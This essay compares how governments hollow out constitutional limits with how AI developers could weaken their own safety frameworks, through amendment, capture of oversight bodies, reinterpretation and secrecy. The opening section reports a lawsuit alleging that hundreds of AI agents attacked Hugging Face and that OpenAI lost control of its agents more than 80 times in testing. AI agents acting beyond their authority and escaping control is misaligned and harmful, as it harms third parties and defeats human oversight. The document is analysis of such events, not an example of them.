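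Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It describes hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

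OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has yet decided who is right.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The unfair-competition law lets a prosecutor rely on violations of other statutes, so the case could still draw on SB 53. The older laws also let a court order a company to change what it does, which goes further than SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million. Bonta's choice resembles the Commission's use of age-discrimination law against Hungary in 2012, but his remedies fit the problem better, because an order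 to monitor experimental models properly would bind OpenAI even if it rewrote its framework.

### The federal threat to state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the laws in California and New York could become targets. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the federal government would need an act of Congress or a favourable court ruling to override one.

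Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that California, New York and Illinois had in effect created a national framework without federal action. In November, Ziosi was still discussing how California should implement SB 53.

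A federal law could also go further than the states have. Under *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text from the Office of Rep. Trahan dated 22 July, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework and practices are adequate to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A developer could still rewrite its framework, but one of these organisations would judge whether the new version was adequate.

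## Which erosion tactics carry over to AI developers

Most of the tactics governments have used against entrenched rules are also open to AI developers, who can often use them more easily. For example, California's law lets a developer rewrite the safety framework it has to follow, which puts the company's leaders in roughly the position of a parliament that can amend the constitution on its own. The main exceptions are tactics that depend on voters.

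### Published comparisons

Few authors have compared AI companies with constitutional states, and most of those who have discuss Claude's constitution rather than safety frameworks. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026 and uses it in training. It sets out the values and character the company wants its AI model Claude to have.

Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, come closest to a full comparison. They argue that different groups write, enforce and interpret the laws under a state constitution, whereas Anthropic does all three for Claude's constitution. They think this arrangement may be closer to "continuous unilateral revision" than to constitutional government. One of their examples is Anthropic's August 2025 change to its consumer data policy, after which users had to opt out if they did not want the company to train on their conversations, and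 the company kept data for five years instead of 30 days.

Their contrast overstates how well states separate powers. After 2010, one party in Hungary wrote the constitution, passed the laws under it and chose the judges who interpreted it. Anthropic's arrangement looks similar, except that Anthropic did not have to take these powers from anyone. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that AI developers in general increasingly combine the functions of a legislature, an executive and a court.

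In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) focuses more on who writes the rules. He describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles govern AI. In 2023 Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model, and only about half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. Abiri faults the company for publishing its 2026 constitution without using that experiment. Letting the public write the rules might well produce better ones, but it would not keep them in place. In Bolivia, for example, judges elected by voters struck down the country's term limit.

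*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) draws on research about democratic backsliding and autocratic legalism, but it is about AI in government agencies, not AI developers. It warns that clear, auditable rules can help a hostile successor do damage without breaking them, because they show exactly where the limits are. A developer's staff could exploit a precise capability threshold in the same way, by building a model that stops just short of it.

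Scholars of AI constitutionalism are still deciding which questions to study. Frazier's *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (2026) introduces a working group that includes Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional amendment. Its agenda has four strands, one of them on enforcement, and leaves the questions under each strand for other scholars to supply. Nobody in this literature seems to have compared each tactic of lawful erosion with what AI developers have done.

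### The tactics compared

| Route or tactic | What it needed in the states | Does a developer meet the condition? | Cases in AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | the votes that the amendment rule requires | yes, often with an ordinary board majority or a management decision | several, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Amendment shortly before a rule applies | the same votes and no waiting period | yes | Anthropic's security footnote of May 2025 |
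| Replacement | a large majority, or an assembly elected under the leader's rules | yes, with no higher threshold than for amendment | version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy |
| Capture: enlarging the guardian body | power to set the number of seats | it varies; Anthropic's charter makes it hard | none known |
| Capture: age or term rules | power to change terms of office | seldom necessary, because terms can be very short | none known |
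| Capture: disabling the guardian body | control of appointments, quorums or money | yes, if staff and investors side with management | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
| Withholding findings | control of official publication | yes | none proven |
| Reinterpretation: redefining a threshold | friendly or frightened judges | yes, because the company interprets its own text | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research; OpenAI's disputed reading of its rule on cyber risk |
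| Non-application | enforcers who do nothing | yes, although state laws now penalise it | OpenAI's computing pledge, according to insiders |
| Moving work outside the rule | another body that the rule does not cover | yes, and more easily | some specialised Claude models, which its constitution does not fully cover |
| Hiding whether a rule applies | control of the relevant facts | yes, and more easily | none proven |
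| Skewing elections | control of election law | no, because the public has no vote | no close equivalent |
| Claiming a popular mandate | an election victory | no | no close equivalent |

The easiest way for an AI developer to erode a safety commitment is to change its text. Fidesz needed two-thirds of parliament to amend Hungary's constitution, and PiS never had enough votes to amend Poland's. Anthropic needs only an ordinary board majority and OpenAI only a management decision, so neither company has an obstacle to get around.

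AI developers can also change a rule more easily just before it would apply. El Salvador's constitution required two successive legislatures to approve an amendment, so Bukele's allies could not amend it in time for him to run again and relied on judges instead. Anthropic's policy has no waiting period for changes, and the company narrowed the insider threats its security standard covered eight days before it activated that standard. A developer also chooses its own release dates, so outsiders may learn that a safety rule was about to apply only after the company has changed it, whereas citizens know years ahead when a president's last term ends.

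Reinterpretation is easier for AI developers than it was for presidents. Presidents had to find a court willing to help, while a developer can ask the employee who runs its safety policy. Safety commitments are also more open to interpretation than term limits. A limit of two terms leaves little to argue about, but a threshold such as doubling the pace of AI progress depends on what counts as progress. In the cases so far, Anthropic and OpenAI at least published their new interpretations.

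Capture carries over less neatly. Enlarging a guardian body works only if somebody else gets to fill the new seats. Anthropic's prospectus provides that the directors chosen by the trust will make up a majority of the authorised board, so if the board grew from seven to nine, the trust would get a fifth seat. The founders would have to change the charter before they could gain a majority by adding seats. If the charter had instead guaranteed the trust exactly four seats, adding two directors would have given the founders' side five of the nine.

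OpenAI's nonprofit board grew from three members immediately after the 2023 crisis to 11 in November 2026. This looks like ordinary rebuilding rather than court-packing, and a packed board would be unlikely to include a critic such as Paul Christiano. But an outsider can infer little from the number of seats alone.

Hungary and Poland lowered retirement ages because the judges they wanted to replace still had years to serve. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so a majority could drop an awkward colleague by not renewing their term. Management does not make that choice, so the risk is more that trustees come to prefer colleagues who cause no trouble.

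The clearest case of capture in an AI company happened without a new rule. *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, attributes Sam Altman's return to OpenAI to pressure from Microsoft, a powerful investor and supplier, and from an "irreplaceable labor force". PiS did not have this kind of leverage over the Constitutional Tribunal. It could pass laws against the tribunal, but it could not make the tribunal's work impossible by having 700 specialists threaten to move to another country's court.

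Neglect can have the same effect more slowly. Scheppele's *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* uses the term "executive underreach" for leaders who let institutions fail for lack of staff, money or enforcement. OpenAI's treatment of its superalignment team fits that description if the reports about the team's computing power are right. A company can deprive a safety team of resources through an ordinary budget decision, without a vote on whether the team should exist.

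### Tactics that depend on voters, secrecy or a second company

A safety commitment mainly protects the public, which has no vote in the company. The closest corporate equivalent to skewing an election is the design of share classes. At Anthropic, a special share lets the founders outvote public shareholders, and Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as saying that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". This resembles Chávez writing the rules for his own assembly, except that investors know the rules before they buy. There is also little reason to think that giving investors more votes would protect a costly safeguard.

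Company leaders have no election victory to cite as a mandate for removing a check, so they appeal to competition instead. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Leaders can use this argument, like a mandate, to justify removing a rule that was right last year. It is easier to test than a mandate, because an outsider can look at what competitors have released.

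AI developers have no voters, which also rules out the remedy that Hungarians used in 2026. Users can switch to a rival and employees can resign, but neither group can elect a new board to restore the old safety policy.

A company can move work outside a rule more easily than a state can. A constitution usually covers any new court or agency that a government sets up, whereas a company can create a subsidiary, sell an asset or license it to somebody else. The best-documented example is Unilever's handling of Ben & Jerry's, which Fried and Reiter (2026) describe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. After a long fight, Unilever gave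 the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream in perpetuity in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses.

The directors kept their seats but no longer controlled the decision. An AI developer could do something similar by licensing a model to a partner that has no comparable safety framework, or by training its next model in an affiliate. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have anticipated this. According to loops, the charter in force in early October 2026 required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees cannot veto a transfer directly, but notice gives them a chance to act through the directors they elect.

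No AI developer is known to have moved a model to another entity to escape its safety framework. A milder version of this tactic has occurred with Claude's constitution, which covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models but does not fully cover some models for specialised uses. According to Abiri, Anthropic confirmed that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same text. Klaassen and Schroeder add that, in later court filings, the company described its government models as less likely to refuse requests that it would prohibit for civilians. Anthropic stated the limit openly in the text, so this is a gap in the rule's coverage rather than a later evasion, though a reader who stopped at the sections on refusing illegitimate orders could easily miss it.

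Secrecy is the largest difference. The Polish government refused to print the tribunal's rulings, but the public knew that the tribunal had ruled. If a developer's test suggests that a model has crossed a threshold and a manager decides that the test was faulty, outsiders may never learn that the result existed. Anthropic's outside reviewers can publicly criticise the reports they see, but this doesn't help when a test result never reaches them.

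AI developers can keep even the rules governing their overseers secret. In Poland, lawyers argue about what the rules on choosing judges mean, but those rules are public. Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, described the trust's governing terms as undisclosed. loops also found signs of a separate, unpublished voting agreement that might restrict whom the trustees can appoint to the board.

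### From states to firms

The pessimistic inference is that entrenchment fails in states, so it will fail in firms. Spelled out, it needs four claims:

- Governments usually manage to empty entrenched rules by lawful means.
- They succeed because they control the people who approve changes and judge compliance.
- A developer's leaders control those people at least as firmly.
- Nobody outside the company can make up for this.

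Versteeg and her colleagues found that presidents evaded term limits on only 17 percent of the occasions when their last permitted term was due to end, but that two-thirds of attempts succeeded. The success rate among attempts may be the better guide for AI developers, because many presidents are content to retire, while every company in a race will at some point want to loosen a costly safeguard.

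The cases support the claim about control. Leaders who could choose the approvers or the judges mostly got their way, while courts in Colombia and South Africa resisted when others had a large say in appointing their judges. Scheppele notes that countries with a single-chamber parliament are especially vulnerable to attacks on their judges, because the courts do most of the work of checking the government. A typical company has one board and no court. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher identifies this lack of an independent judge as the problem, since companies write their safety rules and then judge their own compliance, with predictably poor results.

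How firmly leaders control the guardians varies by company. OpenAI's overlapping boards offer less independent judgment than Anthropic's trust. But before the share offering, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The terms then in force partly supported that doubt, since a large enough majority of stockholders could end the trust and remove its directors.

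Fried and Reiter call that power a "kill switch" and approve of it. They think guardians whom nobody can remove may do too much as well as too little. Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever billions in market value and ended up guaranteeing the sales they wanted to stop. OpenAI's board nearly destroyed the company in 2023, and several of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians can be "worse than useless", and they expect future companies to copy Anthropic's kill switch.

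Their warning deserves attention from anyone who thinks a stronger veto is always safer, but the evidence for it is thin. They find three firms with guardians of this kind and two disasters, and the directors at Ben & Jerry's had settled their disputes with Unilever privately for about twenty years before the disaster there. A kill switch also gives the final say to the people with the most to gain from removing a safeguard. It would make a disaster less likely partly by making the guardians reluctant to use their power, which is close to what critics mean by capture.

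On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees have had the power to overrule the trust since the offering. Lichtenberg explains that if no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. A split among the founders could therefore let investors, who have no duty to favour safety, decide a vote.

The claim that nobody outside can help is the weakest of the four. Hungary's two-thirds parliamentary majority could rewrite the law that bound it, but OpenAI's directors cannot amend Delaware's charity law, and Anthropic's cannot repeal the EU AI Act. Two attorneys general made OpenAI keep a form of nonprofit control it had planned to give up. Companies can lobby and renegotiate, but they still have to persuade officials they did not appoint. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys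 general to modify the agreement because the company's structure was keeping it from getting a good price for its shares.

In *Musk v. Altman* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Teodora Groza calls the conditions set by the attorneys general minimal. She thinks product regulation comes too late, because developers make the most important decisions, about what to research and when to slow down, long before a product exists. Voluntary governance covers those decisions but gives way under commercial pressure. She therefore suggests legal requirements inside the company, such as observers appointed by a regulator or a "golden share" that gives a public authority a direct say in governance.

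A golden share would give a safety framework a real second approver, which most frameworks lack. Its value would depend on what the authority holding it wanted. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to give up contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. If the department had held a golden share, it might have used the share to remove those terms.

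The episode also tested how well a contract protects safety commitments. Abiri points out that the limits Anthropic defended were in its contract and that Claude's constitution played no part. A contract has an advantage over a policy because neither side can change it alone. But both sides can agree to drop a term, and the public is not a party to the contract. The armed forces also kept using Claude in the war with Iran, because they had built it too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. Contract terms would protect a safety commitment better if the other party wanted the safeguard, as an insurer or a rival that had made the same promise might.

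The history of states suggests that a commitment will probably give way once it becomes expensive to keep, if a developer's leaders can amend, interpret and enforce it by themselves. That history is a much poorer guide to a commitment that can't be changed without the consent of a prosecutor or regulator, since governments that captured their courts rarely faced anyone who could block them in this way.

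### Telling a correction from an abuse

Weakening a safety rule may not be a loss, although the discussion so far has treated it as one. Safety frameworks have no counterpart to Landau and Dixon's democratic minimum core, because they deal with uncertain science. If a sixfold safety buffer never had good evidence behind it, a developer that drops it has corrected a mistake. A rule that nobody could loosen would preserve the mistake and might take up staff time that would do more good elsewhere.

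One answer is to look for a core of procedural commitments. Experts who disagree about how capable a model must be before it is dangerous may still agree that a developer should report its test results honestly, let someone independent examine them and not punish staff who raise concerns. *Living constitutions* (2026) makes a similar division in documents that shape a model's values, treating some basic commitments, particularly on human rights and democratic values, as relatively fixed and leaving operational rules open to revision with public participation.

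That division works well for technical thresholds but less well for a promise to stop training, which is neither a measurement nor a procedure. It also does not prevent people from relabelling a safeguard to make its removal look technical. 560 The Answer's *From oversight to coercion* describes this in government contracting, where officials who characterise ethics requirements as ideological can then present removing them as a correction.

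Evidence about motive is therefore still necessary. Two ideas from constitutional scholarship help. Pozen (2019), in *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball*, suggests asking which rules both sides would choose if neither knew who would benefit. Scheppele observes that claiming to speak for the majority does not make a leader an autocrat, but refusing all checks and any rotation of power does. Together with the obvious questions about reasons, timing and interests, these give five tests that work for governments and companies alike:

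- Did the people making the change say in advance what would justify it?
- Was the old rule about to stop them from doing something they wanted to do?
- Who gains, and who bears the added risk?
- Would they accept the same change from a rival?
- Can somebody else still check them and reverse the change?

Hungary's sudden cut in its judges' retirement age clearly fails four of the tests and largely fails the last. The cut had a respectable purpose, as the EU's Court of Justice accepted, but Fidesz had not campaigned on a new constitution, and the judges were an obstacle to a government that was rebuilding the state. The government gained control over who ran many of the courts, and its later compromise showed that it could have lowered the age more slowly. Nor did Fidesz accept similar treatment from a rival. It protested loudly in 2026 when Tisza's twelve-year limit ended the careers of its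 own members of parliament. The Court of Justice could still rule against the cut, but it could not undo the new appointments.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral promise to pause is a more mixed case. The warnings in earlier versions of its policy count as reasons given in advance, but by Anthropic's own account, the situation it had warned about had not yet arrived.

The timing looks worse, because the old rule was getting closer to constraining Anthropic in practice. The company was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. PauseAI notes that TIME reported the change in the same week as the Pentagon dispute, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic simply gave in to pressure, since it refused the Pentagon at the same time.

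Anthropic certainly gained the freedom to keep training and selling models. The public may also benefit if a relatively careful developer stays at the frontier, but that is speculative. The change partly passes the test of whether it would be acceptable from a rival. Developers that did not know whether they would be ahead or behind might well prefer a promise that binds everyone over one that binds only the most scrupulous. But they would probably not agree to let each company decide for itself, as Anthropic does, whether its competitors had released it from the promise.

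Pozen accepts that breaking a norm can be defensible when it helps bring about a rule that is fairer to both sides. His example is a debate about packing the US Supreme Court, which might persuade Republicans to accept fixed eighteen-year terms for the justices. Anthropic could draw only a weak analogy to this by saying that it gave up a promise no one else had made in order to argue for one that all developers would share. The threat of a packed court gives the other party a reason to bargain, but competitors lose nothing when Anthropic relaxes its own rule.

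On the last test, Anthropic does much better than Fidesz. It left the trust in place and soon gave the trustees more power to oversee the policy, and the board can restore the old promise by an ordinary vote. Taken together, the tests suggest that Anthropic retreated under competitive pressure, but did so openly and replaced some of the lost protection. The retreat is a serious weakening, though it differs from using a respectable reason to take over the courts.

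A company that knows critics will look for reasons stated in advance can weaken these tests by filling its policy with warnings. OpenAI's warning in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed would cover almost any retreat. To count for much, a warning has to name an event that outsiders can observe, such as a competitor releasing a model that has a specified ability but lacks a specified safeguard.
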